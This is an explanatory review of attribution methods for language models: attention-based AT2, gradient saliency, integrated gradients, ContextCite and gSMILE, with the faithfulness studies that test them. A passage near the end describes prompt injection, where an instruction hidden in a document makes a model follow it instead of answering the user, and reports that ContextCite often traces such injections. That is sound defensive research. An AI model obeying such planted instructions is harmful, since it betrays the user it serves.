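The comparison favours AT2 in one respect, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it to predict the effects of ablation and then scored it on those effects, while average attention and gradients had no such training. The result therefore shows that attention weights contain enough information to predict what happens when parts of the input are removed. It doesn't show that the raw heatmap is reliable, and the heatmap still performed poorly on one of the models. More independent support comes from a practical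 test on questions whose answers require two passages hidden among irrelevant ones. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the model's answers, and improved them more than selecting passages by average attention or by a surrogate with 32 ablations, although AT2 used coefficients learned from the same dataset.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues name several limits of AT2. It adds up separate scores, so it cannot represent two words that matter only together, like "not" and "boring". Attention also affects the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to the evidence for both, so the scores for "cat" will include some of the evidence for "dog". Fast implementations of attention don't store the weights, so AT2 has to recompute them. The coefficients are also specific to one model. AT2's page on PyPI,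 a public index of Python packages, offers ready-made sets for a few popular models, but anyone using a different model has to train their own.

A high attention weight also doesn't explain why a head attended to a passage. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces the attention pattern to interactions between the features the model represents at the attending position and those at the position it attends to.

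*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea as AT2 to a model that reasons about images. Its method uses attention from every head to predict the effect of hiding an image region. For a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer, this means 1,152 numbers for each region and piece of text. The training data come only from runs where the model answered correctly, so the learned coefficients may not hold for failed runs, which developers often want explained.

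## Gradient saliency tested on text written by Llama and Mistral

In 2020, Bastings and Filippova recommended saliency methods to people who were using attention to find the words behind a prediction. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested that advice on two open chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Gradient saliency beat random scores in three of four comparisons of averages, but only by modest margins. The results were mixed partly because a gradient and a deletion test measure different things.

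### A small change and a removal

Someone who asks which word of a prompt mattered usually wants to know what the model would have done without it. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the word's embedding, which can differ completely from the effect of removing the word.

Suppose a model scores a review that contains the words "superb" and "nice" with the function

$$f = 3\tanh(4z_{\text{superb}}) + 0.5\,z_{\text{nice}}$$

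Each $z$ is the strength of a word's embedding, from 0 (blank) to 1 (as written). The function $\tanh$ rises steeply from 0, then levels off just below 1.

| | superb | nice |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full review | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| Drop in score after removing the word | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The gradient for "nice" is about 31 times as large as the gradient for "superb", but removing "superb" lowers the score six times as much as removing "nice". This happens because the first term of the function is saturated, meaning it has reached its plateau. Halving the strength of "superb" lowers the score by only 0.11, and nearly all of the drop comes as the strength falls from half to zero. The effect of removal depends on the slope all the way from the input to zero, whereas saliency measures only the slope at the input. The two agree if the slope is constant, as in a linear model. Saliency can also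 overstate a word's importance, because a function can be very steep at the input and still return to almost the same value once the word is removed.

Many parts of a language model can saturate, meaning their output levels off. Saturation in the final probability doesn't change how words are ranked, since it scales every word's gradient alike. But saturation deeper in the network can affect one word's gradient and not another's, as in the example.

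The gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the input, which are possible in a photograph but not in text. A pixel can be made slightly darker, but no word corresponds to "superb" at 99% strength.

### Randomisation tests

Researchers had doubts about saliency maps well before anyone applied them to chatbots. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers, including Inception v3, with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. If a map stays the same after all the weights are replaced, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

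When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's layers, the maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradients of the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, produced nearly the same map however many layers they randomised. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model.

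In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so part of the picture in the map comes directly from the photograph.

A further test kept the network's design but scrambled the training labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the scrambled training set but did no better than chance on new images. Gradients and GradCAM changed substantially again, while Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

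*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the tests show about a method, because their results depend on the task and the data. It uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps were visibly different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation's original failure may therefore be partly due to photographs in which one object fills the frame and all reasonable maps look alike.

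Passing is only a minimum requirement for gradients. The gradient in the "superb" example would also pass, because it changes with every number in the formula, but it ranks the two words in the wrong order.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Integrated Gradients handles the "superb" example correctly, assigning 3.0 to "superb" and 0.5 to "nice". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods of this kind can fail in other cases.

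Suppose two models each take a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 3 over that range and keeps rising afterwards. Model B's output climbs from 0 to 4 at an input of 0.8, then falls to 3 at 1 and keeps falling. Integrated Gradients assigns the input 3 in both models because both outputs increase by 3 overall. But a slightly higher input would raise A's output and lower B's. The plain gradient at 1 shows this difference, since it is 3 for A and −5 for B.

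The theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorems don't apply to it.

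The theorems also assume that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is normally true of a black image or an all-zero embedding. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. Features must vary continuously or at least take more than a few values, so the theorems don't directly cover deletion, where a word has only two values, present or absent.

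A user who sees only the attribution may have to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". A coin that picks the second description 30% of the time is right for 70% of rising models and 30% of falling ones, and the two rates add up to 100% whatever the coin's bias. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, under these assumptions, no decision rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

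The guarantee is demanding because it must hold for every model in the class, including strange ones that no training run would produce. Attribution methods may work better on a trained Llama model. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average over a family of polynomial models, and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it.

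Other theorems start from different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that its own result is bleaker, because one score per feature fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, so "not boring" in the four-word review would get a single score. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being several equally good models that rank the features differently, so it matters less to someone explaining one fixed model.

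None of these results settles how gradients perform on an ordinary prompt.

### Nine methods on two chat models

Huang and Chan used five datasets. For IMDb and SST2, the model classifies film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", with 2,000 texts from each dataset. For BoolQ, it reads a passage and answers a true-or-false question. The other two datasets require free text. For TellMeWhy, the model explains why something happened in a story, and for WikiBio, it continues a Wikipedia biography from its opening. In the classification tasks, the attributions are for the model's prediction of the label word. In the free-text tasks, Huang and Chan tested the attributions at every fifth token of the answer and averaged the results.

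The study compared nine attribution methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, the attention weights of the last layer, and Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's representation at a time and measures the effect. Among them is the study's own method, Grad-ELLM, which multiplies attention weights by value vectors and gradients. A token with a high attention weight but a tiny value vector therefore scores low. The control gives every token a random score.

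The methods' running times differ widely. For one IMDb review on the Llama model, attention takes 0.31 seconds, a plain gradient 0.63, Integrated Gradients 6.45 and Value Zeroing 45.

To measure faithfulness, Huang and Chan started from an existing pair of tests that damage the prompt at random. Each test reads a token's attribution score $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. In the sufficiency test, $s_i$ is the probability that the token stays. In the comprehensiveness test, it is the probability that the token goes. Going means that the test sets the token's embedding to zero. The formulas are

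$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the full prompt and for a damaged one. This distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ is for the prompt that mostly keeps high-scoring tokens, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ is for the one that mostly loses them, and $\Delta_0$ is for a blank prompt. If $\Delta_0$ is 0.8 and $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ is 0.4, sufficiency is 0.5. Higher scores are better on both tests.

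Researchers call these tests soft because a token's score sets the probability that it is removed, with no fixed cut-off. Each damaged prompt still has whole tokens missing, so it may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

### The number of words kept

Huang and Chan noticed that the original tests give different methods different amounts of text. A method with generally high scores keeps many words, and a prompt with more words left in it naturally produces an output closer to the original. On IMDb reviews with Llama, the number of words kept ranged from 8 to 80:

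| Method | Words kept on average | Sufficiency (original test) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second here, although they contain no information about the model. They would have ranked well above gradients in the original test simply because they kept almost four times as many words.

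The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text, so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a method scores the words in "funny and not boring" at 0.36, 0.09, 0.81 and 0.16. The test would keep 1.42 words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, so the test keeps an average of 2.2 words, or 55%. The words' ranking by score doesn't change. Huang and Chan repeated this for targets from 5% to 95% and used the area under the resulting curve as a method's final score.

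The corrected tests are fairer, but a method's result still depends on both how well it ranks the words by importance and how well its scores work as probabilities. Gradients weren't designed for the second purpose, so a saliency map could rank the words correctly and still lose points because its scores are too concentrated on a few of them.

### Gradients against random scores

With the correction in place, the averages over the five datasets were as follows:

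| Model | Measure | Gradient saliency | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sufficiency | 0.500 | 0.427 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Comprehensiveness | 0.878 | 0.779 |
| Mistral 7B | Sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.365 |
| Mistral 7B | Comprehensiveness | 0.490 | 0.499 |

Gradients clearly contain some information about which words the models use. Their sufficiency is 17% above random on Llama and 28% above it on Mistral. Their advantage in comprehensiveness is smaller on Llama and absent on Mistral. The Llama comprehensiveness figure deserves some caution because values above 1 on BoolQ raise the average. Such values arise when a partly blank prompt changes the output more than a completely blank one does, which does not seem like especially good evidence for an attribution.

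Although the averages don't show it, the methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the input. But people who look at a heatmap usually read the few darkest words as the explanation. The study offers little support for using these methods to find the five words in a long prompt that produced an answer.

Huang and Chan illustrate the problem using a negative film review whose decisive phrase is "very little positive". When 10% of the words were highlighted, attention marked only "positive", the gradient map missed the phrase entirely, and Grad-ELLM marked all three words. The example concerns plausibility, since a person decided which phrase was decisive, but it shows what a user would have seen.

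Grad-ELLM did well on comprehensiveness, and no method dominated on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM's scores may be somewhat inflated, because Huang and Chan tuned the number of layers it combines for each model and dataset, using the same measures they then used to compare it with the other methods. Plain gradients have no such setting, so this doesn't affect their comparison with random scores.

In an earlier version of the paper, random scores beat gradients on Llama in both sufficiency (0.379 to 0.339) and comprehensiveness (1.078 to 0.756). The result reversed between versions, so it is evidently sensitive to how the experiment is set up.

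The earlier version also includes a conventional deletion test on the two film-review datasets. The test removes tokens in order of their score, 5% at a time, and records how often the model's verdict flips. A higher figure means more flips. Gradients reached 0.234 on Llama and 0.257 on Mistral, against 0.249 for random deletion on both. Deleting the words with the largest gradients therefore changed the verdict about as often as deleting words at random, as one would expect if a gradient is a poor guide to the effect of removing a word. Gradients did do better than random on Llama in the reverse test, which adds tokens back in order of score.

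### Larger models, frozen attention and raw attention weights

Huang and Chan ran two further checks. One used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The other, which they call fixed routing, stores the attention weights from the original prompt and reuses them for the damaged prompts. Normally, when a word is removed, the model redistributes its attention over the remaining words. Reusing the weights prevents this, leaving only the effect of losing the word's content.

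| Test | Measure | Gradient saliency | Last-layer attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Sufficiency | 0.603 | 0.619 | 0.510 |
| Llama 70B | Comprehensiveness | 0.385 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| Llama 8B, fixed routing | Sufficiency | 0.575 | 0.569 | 0.482 |
| Llama 8B, fixed routing | Comprehensiveness | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.466 |
| Mistral 7B, fixed routing | Sufficiency | 0.553 | 0.542 | 0.476 |
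| Mistral 7B, fixed routing | Comprehensiveness | 0.644 | 0.609 | 0.602 |

Gradients beat random scores in all six rows. Their good results under fixed routing make sense, because gradients are more accurate when the function is closer to linear, and freezing the attention weights removes one source of nonlinearity. But a real model redistributes its attention when a word is missing, so fixed routing captures only part of the effect most users want to measure.

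Attention performed better in these tests than criticism of it would suggest. On the 70B model, last-layer attention had the highest sufficiency of all the methods tested. It also did much better than gradients in the earlier deletion test, scoring 0.313 on Llama and 0.335 on Mistral. Huang and Chan conclude from the fixed-routing results that attention is lacking as an attribution method, because several methods outperform it there. The gaps are small, however, and attention beat random scores in every row of the table. These results make it hard to recommend replacing attention with gradients for Llama or Mistral, as Bastings and Filippova's advice would imply.

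All of these tests measure only the model's output. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, showed that this can mislead. Working with image classifiers, they searched for maps that maximise the insertion score, which measures how quickly the prediction returns as the highest-ranked pixels are restored. They then switched off enough of the internal channels that had supported the original prediction to at least halve its probability. The maps kept about 80% of their insertion score, so the selected pixels were restoring the right label mostly through parts of the network that the original prediction hadn't depended on. Zhang and McMillan optimised their maps for the score, whereas a gradient map isn't optimised for anything, so the effect on Huang and Chan's comparison may be small, but nobody has measured it for these models.

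### Why this token and not that one

Huang and Chan explain the model's next-token prediction on its own, which can make an attribution uninformative even when the method works. For example, a model might write a comma when the user has forbidden commas. Much of the preceding text makes a comma likely because a phrase has just ended, but the same text also makes "and" likely. An attribution for the comma will highlight those words, although they don't explain the mistake.

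Contrastive attribution changes the target to the difference between two logits:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{token the model wrote}) - \ell(\text{token it should have written})$$

Suppose the word "halls" adds 3 to the comma's logit and 3 to the logit of "and", while the word "commas" in the instruction lowers the comma's logit by 0.2 and raises the logit of "and" by 0.8. An attribution for the comma alone gives "halls" 3 and "commas" −0.2. A contrastive attribution subtracts each word's effect on "and" from its effect on the comma. This gives "halls" 0 and "commas" −1, so only the word from the instruction stands out.

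This target also avoids the choice between logits and log-probabilities that Nguyen found to matter. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the normalising term is the same for both and cancels.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used this target to study real errors by small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which is closely related to gradient saliency. It starts with $\Delta\ell$ at the output and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. In the simplest version, if two inputs contribute 4 and 2 to a unit's value of 6, they receive two thirds and one third of that unit's relevance. The relevance that reaches an input token is its score. A positive score means that the token pushed the model towards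 the error, and a negative score means that it pushed the model towards the correct alternative.

Attention and other nonlinear steps need special rules. In the variant that Tan and colleagues chose, AttnLRP, the calculation amounts to one backward pass with altered derivatives, multiplied by the input:

$$R \approx h \odot \frac{\partial\, \Delta\ell}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is a token's vector, $R$ holds the relevance of its entries, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They leave the beginning marker and other special tokens out of the heatmap's scale, since attention sinks would otherwise dominate it. They also calculate how relevance passes between tokens from layer to layer, which they call an attribution graph.

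### Errors on four benchmarks

The method needs a single wrong token and a single right one, and most failures have no such pair. Tan and colleagues asked four large language models to find the first token at which an answer went wrong, and had people check the cases where at least two models agreed. They then looked for a replacement token that would have led the model back to a correct answer, and kept only cases where the model had preferred the wrong token by a logit difference of more than 1.

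| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Usable share | Average input in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

The missing replacement token was the most common obstacle on three of the benchmarks. It ruled out 67% of the failures on IFEval and 68% on GAIA2. On EvalPlus, the search often failed earlier, because 43% of cases had no clear first wrong token. The framework does not cover errors that build up over several sentences, which Tan and colleagues leave to future work. Their findings therefore describe only the minority of failures that depend on one token.

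Within that minority, the heatmap of the input was enough to explain most errors on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. The forbidden comma comes from one of these cases. A user asked for a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style without any commas, and the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, broke the rule with its opening words, "In the land of thy golden halls,". The word "commas" in the instruction counted against the comma in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in this one.

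A coding example shows the opposite mistake. The task was to list the even digits between two numbers, given in either order. The small model started its loop at the first number, `a`, instead of the smaller number. An irrelevant "(a" in the prompt had a high score on the heatmap, but its score was much lower for an 8-billion-parameter model.

For some errors, the heatmap was little help and the attribution graph gave more information. One prompt asked the model to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names for a tonic in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, when it should have opened a bracket. The heatmap showed strong support for both "First" and the bracket, so it didn't explain why "First" won by a logit difference of 5.25. The graph showed that the bracket was ahead at layer 16 and that "First" received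 several large contributions after that.

On MATH, a substantial share of errors remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model had correctly written that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.4 and had to supply the next digit. It wrote 0 instead of 1 (the value is about 1.415). A mistake like this arises somewhere inside the calculation, not from any word in the prompt. Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining such errors would require tracing individual neurons, because their graph treats each token's vector at a layer as one unit.

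Across all four benchmarks, the most common diagnosis was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. Some version of this diagnosis will fit almost any error, because if the model preferred the wrong token, the words that supported the right one were by definition too weak. The comparison with larger models is more informative. When a larger model corrected an instruction-following error, the relevance of the instruction shifted towards the right token, but when it repeated the error, the relevance hardly changed.

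People also had to judge whether a heatmap explained an error, and they often disagreed. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of the EvalPlus cases. They were judging plausibility, so their high final agreement shows that they had learned to apply the same standard, but it isn't evidence that the heatmaps are faithful.

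Tan and colleagues tested faithfulness separately on 60 failures from all four benchmarks. They masked the highest-ranked input tokens one at a time until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 masked tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with a related propagation method, and both succeeded every time. Plain gradients took 3.7 and failed in about 3% of cases. On the itinerary prompt, the gradient map highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while relevance propagation highlighted "not allowed" and "commas".

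This suggests that changing the propagation rules fixes some of the problems with plain gradients. But the test does not compare against a random ranking, so it is unclear how many randomly chosen tokens would have had the same effect, especially in the shorter prompts. Moving the model away from its error is also easier than getting it to write the right token, and masking "Japan" might move it away from the error without revealing anything about commas.

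## LIME applied to generated text

LIME deletes whole pieces of the input, which is much closer to what users want to know about than the tiny changes a gradient measures. But applying it to a text generator requires replacing most of the original method. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that answer questions about a supplied document. It looks for the sentences in the document that led the model to write a particular statement.

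### What has to change

LIME's text explanations score single words. ContextCite scores sentences, because a document can be very long. In one of its test sets, the Wikipedia articles averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872. Deleting whole sentences also leaves the remaining text grammatical.

The classifier's score has to go too. ContextCite replaces it with the probability that the model would write the same statement again. Call the document $C$, the question $Q$ and the statement $R$, and let $v$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which sentences remain. Then

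$$f(v) = P(R \mid C_v, Q), \qquad g(v) = \log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$$

where $C_v$ is the shortened document. As with the log-probability of a whole answer, the model only rates the original wording and doesn't generate anything new. If the statement comes from the middle of an answer, the earlier part of the answer stays in place. The regression predicts $g$, the logit of the probability, because a straight line fitted to probabilities can run below 0 or above 1. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become 0, 2.2 and 4.6. When the probability is very small, as it often is for a long sentence, $g$ is practically the log-probability.

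ContextCite shortens a document by keeping each sentence with probability one half. It also drops LIME's kernel, which gave more weight to copies with few sentences removed. For a document of 98 sentences, 95% of the copies contain between 39 and 59 sentences, so most copies differ substantially from the original. A sentence's score is its average effect when about half of the others are missing, whereas leave-one-out measures its effect when all the others are present.

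The last step fits the linear surrogate

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(g(v_i) - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

with $n$ shortened copies, $d$ sentences and a constant $b$. The weight $w_j$ is the attribution of sentence $j$. The penalty at the end, known as LASSO, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Without it, 32 copies could not determine 98 weights, since infinitely many solutions would fit equally well. With it, the number of copies needed grows roughly with $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter. A tenfold longer document needs only slightly more copies, as long as the statement still depends on a handful of sentences.

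One test question was which artist had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Llama 3 8B correctly named Steven Wilson. The sentence introducing his album *Grace for Drowning* scored 1.82, and the one listing King Crimson among his collaborators scored 1.46. Under the surrogate, a score of 1.82 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the statement by about six.

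### The 2024 tests and the cost in model calls

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. They measured the fall in log-probability after removing the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. The study of the attention-based method AT2 later used the same two measures. With only 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, embedding similarity and leave-one-out. A smaller test on Llama 3 70B gave similar results.

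As with AT2, these measures favour ContextCite over attention and gradients. ContextCite had no such advantage over leave-one-out, which is guaranteed to find the single sentence whose removal does the most damage but has to run the model once per sentence. ContextCite's uniform weighting also found more influential sentences than SHAP's kernel, especially when there were few copies to learn from.

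| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per sentence, so about 166 for an average article in the Wikipedia test set |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 per answer |
| Sentence-level LIME on 15 sentences | 1,000 per prompt |
| gSMILE | 32 to 1,024 per prompt |
| Energy-based surrogate | About 20,000 for training, then none |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that ContextCite takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. The calls can run in parallel, and one set of copies serves every statement in the answer, but the total is still large for long inputs. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to agent conversations and used 64 calls where attention-based scoring needed one. At the median of 77 sentences per conversation, that still gave fewer copies than weights to estimate. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to reduce the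 computation leave-one-out needs, such as reusing stored computations, testing larger blocks before single sentences, and running the deletions on a smaller model. The last option explains the smaller model, so it helps only if both models rely on the same passages.

### Prompts with parts missing

A document with half its sentences removed is unlike most of a model's training data. Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. If the model gives a different answer about who visits San Francisco, the regression assigns weight to the sentence about New York, although that sentence doesn't mention San Francisco.

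Deleting words is worse than deleting sentences because it also breaks the grammar. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite on single words, its scores predicted the effects of deletion less accurately. They suggest two reasons, which their experiment doesn't separate: a statement may depend on many words, and words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

A surrogate can accurately predict what the model does with half-empty documents and still misdescribe what it does with the complete document, which is what the user asked about. The usual tests can't detect this because they only check the surrogate on more half-empty documents. Small adjustments can reduce the problem. For the multi-document questions, for example, ContextCite keeps a document's title as long as at least one of its sentences remains, so the model can still tell what the sentence is about.

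### Answers from memory

Given a Wikipedia article on the Australian politician Robert Askin and asked which party he represented, Llama 3 8B correctly answered the Liberal Party of Australia. The highest ContextCite score for any sentence in the article was 0.04, which corresponds to a 4% change in the odds. Deleting parts of the article made almost no difference, probably because the model had learned the answer in training.

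This score correctly reflects what caused the answer, but it will mislead someone who wants to know whether the article supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call identifying what caused an answer contributive attribution and identifying what supports it corroborative attribution. ContextCite provides only contributive attribution, so a low score doesn't mean that the model made something up.

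Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied the problem by controlling what the model knew. They ranked passages by attribution for a base model, then for a copy further trained on texts containing the relevant knowledge. On Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.36 to 0.43 across ContextCite and three other methods, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most.

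Trinh and colleagues call this unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has learned its contents. That holds for corroborative attribution, but in contributive attribution, a passage that the model no longer needs should lose its score. Further training may also have changed the rankings for unrelated reasons. Their other finding, which is harder to dispute, is that none of the methods produced scores that could reliably show whether a passage's knowledge came from the context or from training. A low score can mean either that the model already knew the fact or that the passage is irrelevant.

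Even removing the only copy of a fact may not change the answer. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) masked facts whose key wording appeared in only one region of a long document. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still correctly answered a third of the questions it had got right before the masking, compared with 11% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GPT-6.1 Sol may have remembered those facts, worked them out from the rest of the document or guessed. The better a model is at recovering missing information, the less a deletion shows about what it originally used.

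The missing information can also come from the answer itself. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," ContextCite holds the first sentence fixed while it explains the second. The age follows from the birth year in the answer, so the document's sentence about his birth gets a low score even though the age ultimately depends on it. A related problem arises when someone deletes a step of a model's written reasoning and the model writes it again.

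### A fact stated twice

Consider a report that gives the same figure in a table and in its summary. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if the respective copy is present, and let the output be 1 if the model answers correctly. It does so whenever it can see at least one copy. Leave-one-out gives both copies 0, because deleting either one leaves the other. A linear fit over all four versions, with equal weights and no penalty, gives $0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b$:

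| Table ($a$) | Summary ($b$) | Actual output | Linear fit | Error of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | +0.25 |

The fit is better than leave-one-out because it shows that both copies matter. But it is off by 0.25 at every point, and more data will not help because no linear formula matches all four outputs. The exact formula is $a + b - ab$, and the surrogate has no $ab$ term.

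Suppose instead that the question requires two different facts, so the model answers correctly only if both are present. The best linear fit is then $-0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b$, and both sentences again score 0.5. A user who sees only the scores can't tell whether either sentence would have been enough or both were necessary.

More copies make the scores smaller:

| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out, each | Linear fit, each | SHAP, each |
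|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

With five copies, a random deletion removes all of them only once in 32 times on average. In a run of 32 shortened documents, there is a 36% chance that every document keeps at least one copy, and then the regression finds no effect at all. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected linearity to fail for repeated information and recommended checking the surrogate on a few deletions that it hasn't seen. This check is useful, but with many copies it can miss the same effect, because few of the extra deletions will remove every copy.

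Real documents often repeat facts. Yuan and colleagues found that 19.5% of the questions about long PDFs in their main sample needed a fact that the document also stated outside the officially marked location. For financial reports, the share was 54% across both samples. Claude did the annotation, and two people who independently checked 60 questions mostly agreed with it. The errors they found suggest that the true share is higher.

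They then tested four models on questions with a repeated fact. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers survived masking the marked location but not masking every known copy. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the effect was large for all four.

Masking all copies together is also the proposed fix. When software located the copies, masking them had 78% of the effect of masking the copies the annotator marked. This method shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read.

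*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach with RISE, which credits a passage only for information that the rest of the context can't supply. By that rule, neither copy of the figure in the report should get much credit. RISE is useful for finding irreplaceable passages, but not for finding the source of an answer. A third option is to add interaction terms such as $ab$ to the surrogate. Two sentences need one such term, but 98 sentences need 4,753, one for each pair, so this approach depends on most interactions being zero.

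### Where deletion works well

Most of these problems don't arise when a short answer depends on one passage, the document states the answer only once, and the model doesn't already know it. LIME can also handle several passages if their effects add up. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered, and removing both lowered the logit by nearly the sum of their separate effects. A surrogate trained on 32 shortened copies of the text predicted the model's behaviour well.

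Prompt injection is an even better case. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the model follows it instead of answering the user. The model is unlikely to have written the resulting text from memory, and a single passage is usually responsible. On Llama 3 8B, ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-generated ones. The paper's main text puts this rate above 95% for both types of attack, which is true for Llama but not for Phi.

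In one of the failures, the hidden instruction told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a Japanese pool player. The model added a wrong reference to 10-ball but otherwise based its answer on the article, so other sentences scored higher than the instruction. Explaining only the words about 10-ball would probably have worked better than explaining the longer statement.

### gSMILE

ContextCite needs token probabilities. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of LIME that needs only text. The method removes or replaces words in the prompt, generates a new answer each time, and measures how far that answer is from the original. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement that would turn the word embeddings of one text into those of the other. LIME's weighted regression, which uses the same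 distance in its kernel, then estimates how much each prompt word contributes to the change.

ContextCite estimates which sentences made a particular statement likely. gSMILE instead estimates which words of the prompt change the answer as a whole, so its heatmap doesn't show where a single false claim in the answer came from.

To test whether the linear surrogate fits, Dehghani and colleagues used the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" and reported weighted $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit:

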